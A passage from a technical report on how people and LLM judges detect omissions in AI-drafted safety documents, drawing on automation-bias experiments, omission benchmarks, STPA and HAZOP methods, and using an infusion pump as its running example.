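Experts can also overlook a hazard when no diagram has misled them. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems for the reactor core because their control cables were not far enough apart. Someone who reviewed the analysis of each cooling system separately might have found nothing wrong. The pump could have the same weakness if its main and backup alarms shared one battery.

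### When an automated aid stays silent

A reader may also treat an AI draft as if the system had already checked it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of doing one's own checks. In their terms, a person makes an omission error by failing to act because the aid gave no alert, and a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice. Both terms refer here to the person's mistakes, whereas elsewhere in this report they refer to faults in a document.

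Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for those without it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%).

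Wrong advice misled people more often than missing advice did, contrary to the common view. This result should be read with some caution because the scoring was lenient on omissions. Any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it.

The 3% is at least as informative, because it means that the unannounced events were easy to see for anyone looking at the gauges, and that people largely stopped looking when they had an aid. Similarly, a reviewer who would have asked for a low-flow blockage test when starting from a blank page could read an AI-generated test plan without one and not notice that it is missing.

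Students who used the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who worked alone. A pump team might likewise write a better test plan with an AI draft than without one, but be less likely to notice tests the draft leaves out.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports several possible reasons for the lapses. One is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. People may also do this with a computer they treat as a teammate. In Skitka's questionnaires, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. However, they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

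Professional training does not obviously protect against bad advice. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. Afterwards the same pilots said this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Warnings helped with wrong advice only

Skitka also tried to reduce both errors, in an experiment with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. One group heard only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges. A second group heard that they must check them, and a third also learned about the two errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

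Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59. It had no detectable effect on missed events, which averaged 1.85 of six over the whole experiment. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a detectable effect on either error.

The prompt did not reduce missed events because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not remind anyone to look at the gauges when it gave none. A "verify this claim" note in the margin of an AI draft has the same limitation.

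The result for pairs is less conclusive. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, and with 48 crews of each size the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that adding a second person provides little protection when both people depend on the same aid.

### From the cockpit to the document

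Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) applies these two errors to nuclear regulators who use AI to help review safety submissions. He warns that when the system flags nothing, a reviewer may take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, even though the system may just be unable to detect the problem. He argues that a review aid that is right 95% of the time does the most damage after its users have learned that they rarely need to check it.

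There is good reason to doubt that the flight results apply to regulators. The students had to keep a joystick on target, and a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds. Regulators have months and can reread a page as often as they like. Stein accepts that the lack of time pressure helps, as do several layers of review and a written record of the reasoning. But he expects new problems over those months, because reviewers get used to reliable output and responsibility spreads across the team. He argues this without testing it in an experiment, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

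Closer evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the design. Twenty practicing primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
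- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- no recognition of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose symptoms the draft put down to a stomach bug

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts with no edits. Only one physician caught and corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

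Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in their study caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that people are selectively blind to omissions. Fox and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers and found that the models did much worse on omissions, but they call the comparison with physicians "indicative only" because the tasks and texts were different.

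The finding should be taken seriously, but it rests on four errors and 20 physicians, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two types. The omissions were also easier to challenge than many in a safety document. The draft about the sick child left out ketoacidosis but also gave reassuring advice about stomach viruses, which a physician who read the child's symptoms could recognize as wrong. Even so, only five of the 20 flagged it. A hazard analysis that never mentions the MRI scanner has no such passage for a reviewer to object to.

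### How much of the common view holds for people

The common view is right, as a matter of logic, that nobody can certify an open-ended document as complete by judging its contents and whatever else comes to mind. But the experiments don't support the claim that people reliably catch false statements and overlook only omissions. The students followed wrong instructions more often than they missed unannounced events, and the physicians missed most errors of both types.

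How easily people notice an omission seems to depend heavily on what they have in front of them. Students who monitored reliable gauges themselves, without an aid, missed almost nothing. Mechanics who had only an incomplete diagram and their own memory allowed for less than half of what was missing from it. The tasks were very different, so the comparison only suggests that a pump reviewer will do better when checking each of the 40 requirements against the test plan than when given the plan alone and asked whether anything is missing.

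## Asking another model what is missing

A company that drafts hundreds of test plans with AI may want a second model to review them, since few teams have enough engineers to read every draft closely. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. No reviewer can prove that an open-ended list is complete, but an LLM judge might find more gaps than a person would. Researchers can measure this by deliberately removing items from a text, called seeded omissions, and counting how many each reviewer finds.

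### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and software changes, gave a model both versions, and asked which lines were missing. This is about as easy as the task can be, and a short program could do it without error. The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the software changes.

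The researchers also inserted lines from Harry Potter and asked three of the models to find them. On poems, all three had an F1 of about 99.5% for inserted lines, but only 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% for deleted ones. Inserted lines may have been easier to find partly because a line from Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem, even to a reader who hasn't compared the two versions. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may be less reliable for checking a nearly complete draft.

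Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each word. Unlike an inserted line, a deleted line leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits the explanation, but the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. Nobody can add such markers to a real draft without already knowing where the gaps are. A drafting model that marks its own gaps might help a later reviewer in the same way, although the experiment didn't test that.

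These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists the same top scores from 14 models, so it doesn't show how newer ones perform. A current model that can run code could write the comparison program. Fu and colleagues warn that solving their benchmark wouldn't prove that a model handles omissions well, because a real reviewer seldom has the complete version to compare with the draft.

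### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Fox and colleagues built a more realistic test. Their judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note about it, then decides whether the note is sound. To create the notes, they had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, audited the lists, and repaired a note until it contained the listed facts. They then made copies with one error each. In 298 of the 500 resulting pairs, the flawed copy lacks a fact, such as an antibiotic allergy, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement. The main results use 495 of these pairs, 293 with omissions, and 112 complete notes.

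The researchers compared eight judge designs, which combined three choices:

- The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

All eight used the same GPT-family model, with reasoning turned off and answers kept short. The researchers chose this setup to reflect companies' budgets.

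The first measure is paired discrimination, which shows how often a judge rates the flawed note below its complete twin:

$$\text{paired discrimination} = \frac{\text{pairs with the flawed note rated lower} + \frac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The best design on omissions rated the flawed note lower in about 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in about 41%, which gives 0.634 when ties count as half.

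A good paired score may be of little practical use, because a reviewer has only one draft and no complete version to compare it with. Scores also vary between notes for reasons unrelated to omissions. For example, a judge might give one complete note an 8 and its flawed copy a 7, then give another complete note a 10 and its flawed copy a 9. It would order both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off would separate the flawed notes from the complete ones.

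A company therefore needs to know how many notes with omissions the judge flags (its detection rate) and how many complete notes it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). Neither figure means much alone, since a judge that flags every note detects every omission. Four of the eight designs show the problem:

| What the judge checked | Answer | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
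|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The third design detects far more omissions than the others, but it also flags almost a third of the complete notes. None of the eight met the researchers' standard for being usable, which requires a detection rate clearly above the false-alarm rate and a false-alarm rate of 10% or below.

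### Better prompts made the judge more suspicious

Fox and colleagues tested whether asking a judge to look for omissions helps it find them. They used a judge that their company runs in production, whose prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout, so the instruction did improve the judge, but not enough to make it usable.

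In another test, the judge flagged more texts when asked to check completeness, but was no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. Physicians had labelled the medical texts as either correct or containing one wrong statement, and none of the errors was an omission. With the request added, the judge flagged 96.8% of the faulty texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%.

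The team also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 percentage points of paired discrimination on the notes used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new notes. Anyone who tunes a review prompt on a few old test plans could be misled in the same way.

A Gemini-family judge given the same completeness prompt detected omissions much better than any of the eight GPT designs. It flagged 19.1% to 20.5% of the notes with omissions and only 0.9% to 3.6% of the complete ones. Gemini could not run with reasoning turned off, so the improvement may come from the model family, the reasoning or both. Its paired discrimination was still much higher for added or altered content (0.961) than for omissions (0.683).

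### The same difference in word lists

Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in their reviewer experiment, which used non-medical material. They gave models 240 lists of words with a particular meaning and asked which words to remove and which to add. Each list came in three versions: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words missing.

| Reviewer | Added words caught | Missing words restored | Unneeded additions per correct list |
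|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught added words about six to seven times as often as they restored missing ones. The largest model restored more, but it also proposed over five extra words for lists that were already complete. Some of these may be real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks. Even so, if a hazard reviewer behaved this way, the pump's engineers would have to sort a few real gaps from many doubtful suggestions.

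GPT-5.1 looked far more balanced. When given a clear rule and shown all 15 candidate words, it caught 94.3% of the added words and restored 63.6% of the missing ones. However, it also proposed unneeded removals for 64.0% of the correct lists and unneeded additions for 54.4%. Chen and colleagues subtract these rates, which leaves 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for missing ones. The 9-point difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

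This subtraction is probably too harsh. An edit counted as a detection only if it named the exact word the researchers had added or removed, while any unneeded edit counted as a false alarm. A model could find a missing word and still lose credit because it tended to suggest others. The adjusted figures are better evidence that GPT-5.1 suggests too many unneeded edits than that it can't find missing words.

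### Incomplete requirements

The closest of these tests to engineering practice is by Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*. They asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to assess 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station, and compared the answers with the agreed judgments of three evaluators. Each model assessed the requirements 100 times. Claude Opus 4.7 typically found 33% of the issues that the evaluators had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the places where they saw none. GPT-5 found 47% and wrongly flagged 24%. (The abstract combines the 47% and the 11% as if they belonged to one model.)

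Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the issues. Results also varied widely between runs. Claude Opus 4.7 found from 13% to 50% of the issues with the same prompt and requirements, so a team that runs the review only once can't tell whether it got a good run or a bad one.

Claude missed half of the completeness problems in a typical run and every problem with whether a requirement was necessary. These figures are less informative than they sound, because the reported rates imply that only two of the 13 requirements had a completeness problem and only one had a necessity problem.

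This study also uses "complete" in a narrow sense. A requirement such as "the pump shall sound an alarm when the line is blocked" is incomplete if it gives no time limit. Shefa and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps within a requirement. They did not test whether a model would notice if the whole blockage requirement were missing, which is probably harder because there would be no sentence to examine.

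### List the facts, then check each one

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues stopped asking whether anything was missing and instead had the judge look for particular facts. This approach, enumerate-then-check, first lists what should be present and then tests each item against the draft. Their pipeline works as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
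2. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. About 38 remain.
3. For each fact, a judge decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. A further step rechecks the facts marked absent.
4. A rule flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Keeping the note out of the first step prevents its gaps from influencing the list. A model that had just read a note that didn't mention allergies might leave them off the list.

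The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes that had an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It did better on critical omissions, detecting 39.7% of them. Each flag identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it without rereading the whole consultation.

Much of this came from the rule in the last step. The researchers also tried averaging the answers into a coverage score, but complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, the rule detected 20.6% of omissions and the average detected 7.6%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A pump test plan that lacks only the free-flow test would pass most coverage thresholds, because it covers 39 of 40 requirements, or 97.5%.

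Flagging every absent fact doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers extended the rule to facts of middling importance, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Exclusions in a safety document need a stated reason, so more of these flags might be worth investigating there.

The list provides only part of the benefit. On the smaller set, giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634 when it still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which answered separately for each fact, reached 0.786. An engineer who pastes the pump's 40 requirements into a prompt and asks "Does this plan cover everything?" may therefore get much less from the list than one who asks about each requirement in turn.

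### One call with room to reason

The prompt-rewriting program also produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. It performed poorly at first because the judge had reasoning turned off and little space to list and check the facts. With a larger reasoning budget, the same prompt became the best detector in the study. The researchers ran it three times per note and flagged a note if at least two runs scored it below 10 out of 10. This detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

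This method costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline. It also remained very good at spotting added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.978 against the pipeline's 0.661. The pipeline is weak at this because adding an invented statement doesn't remove any of the listed facts, so a company using the pipeline would need a separate check for false statements. But a reader can't tell from a score of 9 which fact is missing.

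More reasoning helped some prompts much more than others. It raised the ordinary judge's paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, but the score for a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples rose by only 0.013, which could be chance. A judge with both the list and the larger reasoning budget reached 0.699, below the 0.786 for separate answers. Reasoning is worth turning on, but in this study it didn't replace checking each item.

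These results call for some caution because Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and designed the pipeline themselves. They also built the benchmark by listing facts in transcripts, as the pipeline does, so the test may favour it. They partly address this by testing a simpler fact-checking recipe that used different prompts and didn't use the model that built the benchmark. It scored 0.817 for paired discrimination on omissions, although its own rule flagged nearly every complete note. A physician sided with the pipeline in all ten of the disagreements they examined, but that physician is a co-author of the paper. The prompts, benchmark and judgments are public, so other researchers can repeat the main comparisons.

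### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it in the diagnosis. Of the 57 omissions of this kind, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four.

These arguably still count as omissions, even though a careful reader could find the fact. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the one removed, so a clinician who looked only at the examination section would miss it.

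This problem could be more serious in safety documents, which often mention the same item in a summary, a table and a detailed section. Suppose the introduction to the pump's test plan requires the blockage alarm to sound within ten minutes at 1 millilitre per hour, but the test itself is missing. A judge asked whether the plan contains this limit will find it in the introduction and answer yes. It would be better to ask the judge which numbered test checks the limit. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

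### What a pass is worth

A team that runs one of these checks wants to know how far to trust a draft that passes. The answer depends on how common omissions were beforehand. Let $p$ be the share of drafts with an omission, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(\text{omission} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 drafts have an omission. The pipeline would flag about 74 of them and miss 226. It would also flag about 19 of the 700 complete drafts and pass 681. Of the 907 drafts that pass, 226 (25%) have an omission, compared with 30% before the check.

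The same calculation for the other methods, again assuming that 30% of drafts have an omission, gives:

| Check | Detection | False alarms | Chance of an omission after a pass | Chance of an omission after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 30% | 35% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 25% | 80% |
| Single call with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 22% | 72% |

A flag from either of the last two methods is well worth investigating, but a pass is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. For a pass to lower the chance of an omission to 5%, a check with a 5% false alarm rate would need to detect about 88% of the drafts with omissions. A second check adds protection only if it catches omissions the first one misses. The single call alone flagged at least one faulty note from 77 of the 112 consultations, and adding the pipeline raised that to 84.

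Detection and false-alarm rates can be very different on real documents. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products. An earlier audit had cleared 174 of them, and the other 87 had a known omission. With its original threshold, the single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission and 44.2% of the cleared ones, though some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the threshold on the real notes, detection fell to 32.2% and false alarms to 5.2%. A note that passed would then still have a 23% chance of containing an omission, much as before.

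The original threshold might still suit some safety teams better. At those rates, a draft that passed the check would have about a 10% chance of an omission, down from 30%, though the check would flag 56% of all drafts. A hospital that produces thousands of notes a week could hardly reread that many, but a pump manufacturer with a dozen safety documents could, and would probably prefer the extra reading to a missing hazard.

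### Using a judge on the pump's documents

None of these experiments tested a complete hazard analysis, test plan or safety case. The results are most likely to apply to a test plan that engineers check against written requirements, because the requirements serve the same purpose as the transcript. The first step may be easier, since the pump's 40 requirements are already numbered. The judge can then look for each requirement separately, give the number of the test that covers it, and list every requirement that isn't covered instead of averaging the gaps into a single score.

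The detection rates probably won't carry over to compliance and safety documents. Clinical notes are short, each benchmark note had only one planted error, and the judges were older than today's best models. The right passage might be harder to find in a 200-page document, but explicit requirements might make it easier to decide whether a passage is good enough. A team can roughly estimate its own rates by removing known tests from old, well-reviewed plans and running the judge on both versions. The experience with real clinical notes suggests that the team should also try the judge on ordinary drafts before choosing a threshold.

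A hazard analysis, by contrast, has no transcript to compare it with. If the judge has to list the hazards itself, it may leave out the same kinds of items as the model that wrote the draft. If both omit the MRI scanner, the judge could check every hazard on its list correctly and still pass the analysis.

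## Building the list of what should be there

A reviewer who writes the reference list before opening the draft can avoid repeating some of the draft's omissions. If the reviewer instead asks a model to extract the obligations from a pump's draft hazard analysis and then checks the analysis against that list, recall will be 100% no matter how many hazards the analysis omits, because every item on the list came from the analysis.

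Asking the model that wrote the draft to make a new list isn't much better. Tetteh and colleagues have a tool in which software creates the entries and a model fills them in. They ran it three times for an infusion pump, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with different random seeds. Each run produced exactly 120 entries and covered almost the same themes, so a hazard missing from the first run would probably be missing from the others too.

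A list from a different model may have the same omissions as the draft. The study reports the losses (harms the analysis should prevent) that four models listed for the pump. Only Claude Sonnet 4 included infection from a contaminated fluid path. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 left it out, so checking a draft by one of these three against a list from another would not reveal the omission. Newer models may include infection, but a team can't tell in advance what they will omit. The list therefore needs sources outside the model, such as the applicable standards, the pump's design and records of past failures.

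### Splitting clauses into single obligations

One clause of a standard often contains several duties. A hypothetical clause for the pump might read: "The pump shall sound an alarm and stop the motor when air enters the line or the line is blocked, within the stated time limit, at every flow rate." A draft that mentions only a blockage alarm has addressed this clause in some sense. Splitting it gives four obligations:

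- The alarm sounds when air enters the line.
- The motor stops when air enters the line.
- The alarm sounds when the line is blocked.
- The motor stops when the line is blocked.

A good rule is to split a requirement wherever a draft could meet one part and miss another. The time limit and the flow rates apply to all four obligations, so the reviewer copies them into each entry, preferably in separate columns. Otherwise a draft could pass with "the alarm sounds" and no time limit.

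Such details are common in real requirements. Arora, Sabetzadeh and Briand (2019), in *An empirical study on the potential usefulness of domain models*, marked up three industrial documents with 485 requirements in total and found 358 conditions, constraints and objects that an author could leave out while keeping the rest of the requirement. A reviewer who only ticks off requirement numbers could miss any of these omissions.

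Conditional requirements need particular care because models often don't meet them unprompted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle requirements that a prompt doesn't state. The models met an unstated requirement almost every time in 41.1% of cases, but in only 22.9% of cases when the requirement was conditional, such as mentioning visas if a trip is international. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may guess better.

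### Four questions about every command

A standard covers only the dangers that its authors foresaw, and it may say little about a particular design. STPA, the hazard-finding method that looks at commands, starts from the design instead. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back.
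3. Find the ways in which each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out the scenarios that could cause those unsafe commands or otherwise lead to a hazard.

The third step is the most mechanical. For each command, or control action, the analyst asks what happens if it is not given, given wrongly, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or applied too long. Five control actions for the pump produce 20 entries:

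| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist sets the dose limit | The drug has no limit | The limit is too high for a child | The limit arrives after the infusion starts | An old limit stays after the drug's strength changes |
| Nurse sets the flow rate | The last patient's rate remains | The rate is ten times too high | The rate changes before the new bag is attached | A high starting rate continues too long |
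| Nurse runs the infusion | The patient gets no drug | The drug goes to the wrong patient | The infusion starts before the nurse clears air from the line | The infusion runs past its ordered end |
| Controller stops the motor | The motor runs with air in the line | A false alarm interrupts a vital drug | The motor stops after air has reached the patient | The motor restarts before the nurse removes the air |
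| Controller closes the door clamp | The clamp stays open when the door opens | The clamp closes during a normal infusion | The clamp closes after the door opens | The clamp releases while the door is open |

Each cell becomes one obligation, because the hazard analysis must either address that case or explain why it can't occur.

The work grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives the example of a small system with 20 control actions, for which the list could need 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The researchers therefore tried giving part of the work to GPT-4o. People supplied the losses, hazards and control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and the model wrote 50 unsafe control actions. Reviewers judged 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but not useful, and 5 incorrect.

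That is a precision of 78% for useful entries, but recall is unknown because nobody counted the unsafe actions missing from the 50. The reviewers also approved 49 of 50 scenarios. This result is weaker than it looks because 22 of those scenarios concerned hazards that the handbook gives as examples for other systems, such as a satellite being unable to collect scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 "correct and useful", although a satellite's data is irrelevant to an analysis of wheel brakes.

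### What completeness by construction covers

Because software creates the four entries for each control action, Tetteh and colleagues describe their tool's analyses as complete "by construction". In their main demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself as a safety-relevant system. The software created 156 entries, and the model filled each one with an unsafe case. Every case had a link to a hazard and a constraint meant to prevent it.

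This guarantee covers only the control actions in the diagram. The model wrote the losses, hazards and control structure freely, without any such guarantee. At four entries per control action, its 156 entries correspond to 39 control actions. Claude Sonnet 4's analysis of the same tool, from the same description, was also complete by construction but had 224 entries, or 56 control actions.

The infusion pump shows the same spread. These are averages over three runs:

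| Model | Entries for the pump | Control actions implied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 64 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99 | about 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 120 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 207 | about 52 |

A longer list isn't necessarily better, because one model may split "set the infusion" into three control actions where another has one. You can't tell from the completion rate whether a list is shorter because it splits actions less finely or because it is missing a controller.

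A missing loss doesn't show in the completion rate either. In this method, each unsafe action links to a hazard, and each hazard links to a loss. If infection isn't among the losses, the model can fill in every entry without adding it. Tetteh and colleagues also checked the 15 hazards that Opus had listed and found that each appeared in at least one unsafe action. This check can catch a listed hazard that was left out of the unsafe actions, but not a hazard missing from the list.

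The model's analysis also depends on the description it starts from. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini three descriptions of the tool without changing its components. The shortest, at 66 words, didn't mention the part that compares answers from several models, and a keyword search of the resulting analysis found nothing about that comparison. Stronger models can fill some of these gaps. When Opus and Sonnet analysed a code-review assistant, they identified the risk of malicious instructions hidden in its input, although its description hadn't mentioned that risk.

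For the pump, it makes sense to focus expert review on the control diagram. A nurse, a pharmacist and a service technician could each check whether it includes every command they give. Omitting one control action leaves four obligations off the list, and the later steps are unlikely to restore them.

### Guide words for physical quantities

Some dangers are easier to find from the physical process than from the commands. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each process variable, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a set of guide words. Applied to the pump's flow, they give:

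- No flow: a blockage closes the line, or the motor stops.
- More flow: the drug runs freely into the patient.
- Less flow: a kink narrows the line.
- Reverse flow: blood moves back up the line.
- Other than the intended flow: the line carries air or the wrong drug.

Reverse flow isn't in the table of control actions, and a team that used only STPA might not think of it until it worked out the scenarios, if at all. Several of the other deviations repeat entries from the table, but this does little harm because the team can remove duplicates later.

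Both methods list deviations more reliably than causes. "No flow" covers the case where an MRI scanner's magnet stops the motor, but it doesn't identify the magnet as a possible cause. STPA deals with causes in its fourth step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal process for this step, intended to let reviewers check scenarios for completeness and find gaps. A better structure may show that nobody has considered why a motor would ignore a command, but identifying the magnet as a reason still requires knowing that a magnet can stop a motor.

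### Lists of past failures

Items on the list often come from an accident or a near miss. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, collects such experience in long lists of prompts. Philip Koopman, who helped lead its development, described it in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. These include a lightning strike on a moving car and whether the car can spot pieces of black tire tread on new black asphalt. A team that applied a guide word to "visibility" might never think of the tire treads.

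UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, calls the prompts non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add their own. The prompts also don't transfer directly to a pump, because UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, used light road vehicles as its example and made no specific attempt to cover other applications. The pump team can borrow the prompts' format and take the content from the FDA's hazard lists, hospital incident reports, complaints and recalls.

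Turning a report into an obligation requires judging how far to generalise. Suppose a hospital reports that a pump stopped when a nurse wheeled it past an MRI scanner. "Address strong magnetic fields near the pump" is about right. "Address MRI scanners on the third floor" is too narrow, and "address the environment" is so broad that a sentence about humidity would satisfy it.

Incident reports are biased towards old designs. If the new pump is the first with a touchscreen, its manufacturer will have no reports of a wet glove changing the dose. Control actions and guide words are more useful for new designs because they don't depend on past incidents.

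### Comparing with a model of the domain

A domain model is a diagram of the main things in a field and how they relate. For the pump, it might include the nurse, the pharmacist, the battery and the dose limit, with a line showing that the pharmacist sets the limit. If no requirement mentions the pharmacist and the limit together, a requirement may be missing.

Arora and colleagues measured how often such clues would appear. In three industrial cases, experts built domain models for 35 requirements each, and the researchers linked every requirement to the parts of the model it mentioned. In each of 100 runs, they then deleted requirements at random and counted the parts of the model that no remaining requirement supported. Deleting 10 of the 35 requirements left between 15.3% and 23.4% of the model unsupported, depending on the case.

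The method was much less sensitive to missing details than to missing whole requirements. In one case, deleting five requirements left 12.5% of the domain model unsupported, while deleting five conditions left 1.5%. Across all three cases, a missing requirement had on average 4.4 times the effect of a missing condition, constraint or object. A domain model might reveal that the pump has no battery requirement, but it is a poor way to notice that the blockage test lacks a flow rate.

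Repeated mentions of a concept also hide gaps. In the least sensitive case, the requirements mentioned each concept 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.5 and 1.7 in the other two. If six pump requirements mention the battery, deleting the one about its ageing leaves five mentions, and the battery still looks covered.

These percentages measure available clues, not omissions found. Arora and colleagues didn't test whether analysts would notice the clues, and they didn't count the false alarms from concepts that authors had deliberately left unstated. The models were also unusually good because experts worked on them without time pressure and spent six to eight hours with the researchers on each case, in addition to their own work.

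Reusing an existing domain model takes less work than building one. In *A Preliminary Study on the Potential Usefulness of Open Domain Model*, Zhao, Zhang and Lian (2022) used models from the internet that other people had built for other purposes. Many of the concepts in such a model may be irrelevant to a given system, so the researchers looked for patterns in the concepts that requirements tended to include. Using their best pattern improved F2, a score that gives recall more weight than precision, by 146% in one domain and 223% in the other. The comparison was with using no pattern, so the gains are stronger evidence that an online model needs filtering than that the filtered model is complete.

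### Comparing with similar specifications

A manufacturer that has built pumps before can also compare the new specification with the old ones. If every old specification had several security requirements and the new one has none, a reviewer should ask why.

Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Peers*, tested this on quality requirements for software, which they sorted into 11 categories such as security, performance and legal. They deleted requirements from selected categories and had seven methods rank all 11 by how likely each was to have a gap. The simplest method calculates a score for each category:

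$$\text{deficit} = \frac{\text{average count in earlier projects} - \text{count in this project}}{\text{standard deviation of the counts in earlier projects}}$$

If earlier pumps had an average of six security requirements, with a standard deviation of two, and the new pump has one, the deficit is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. The same shortfall would give a smaller deficit if the number of requirements had varied more among the earlier pumps.

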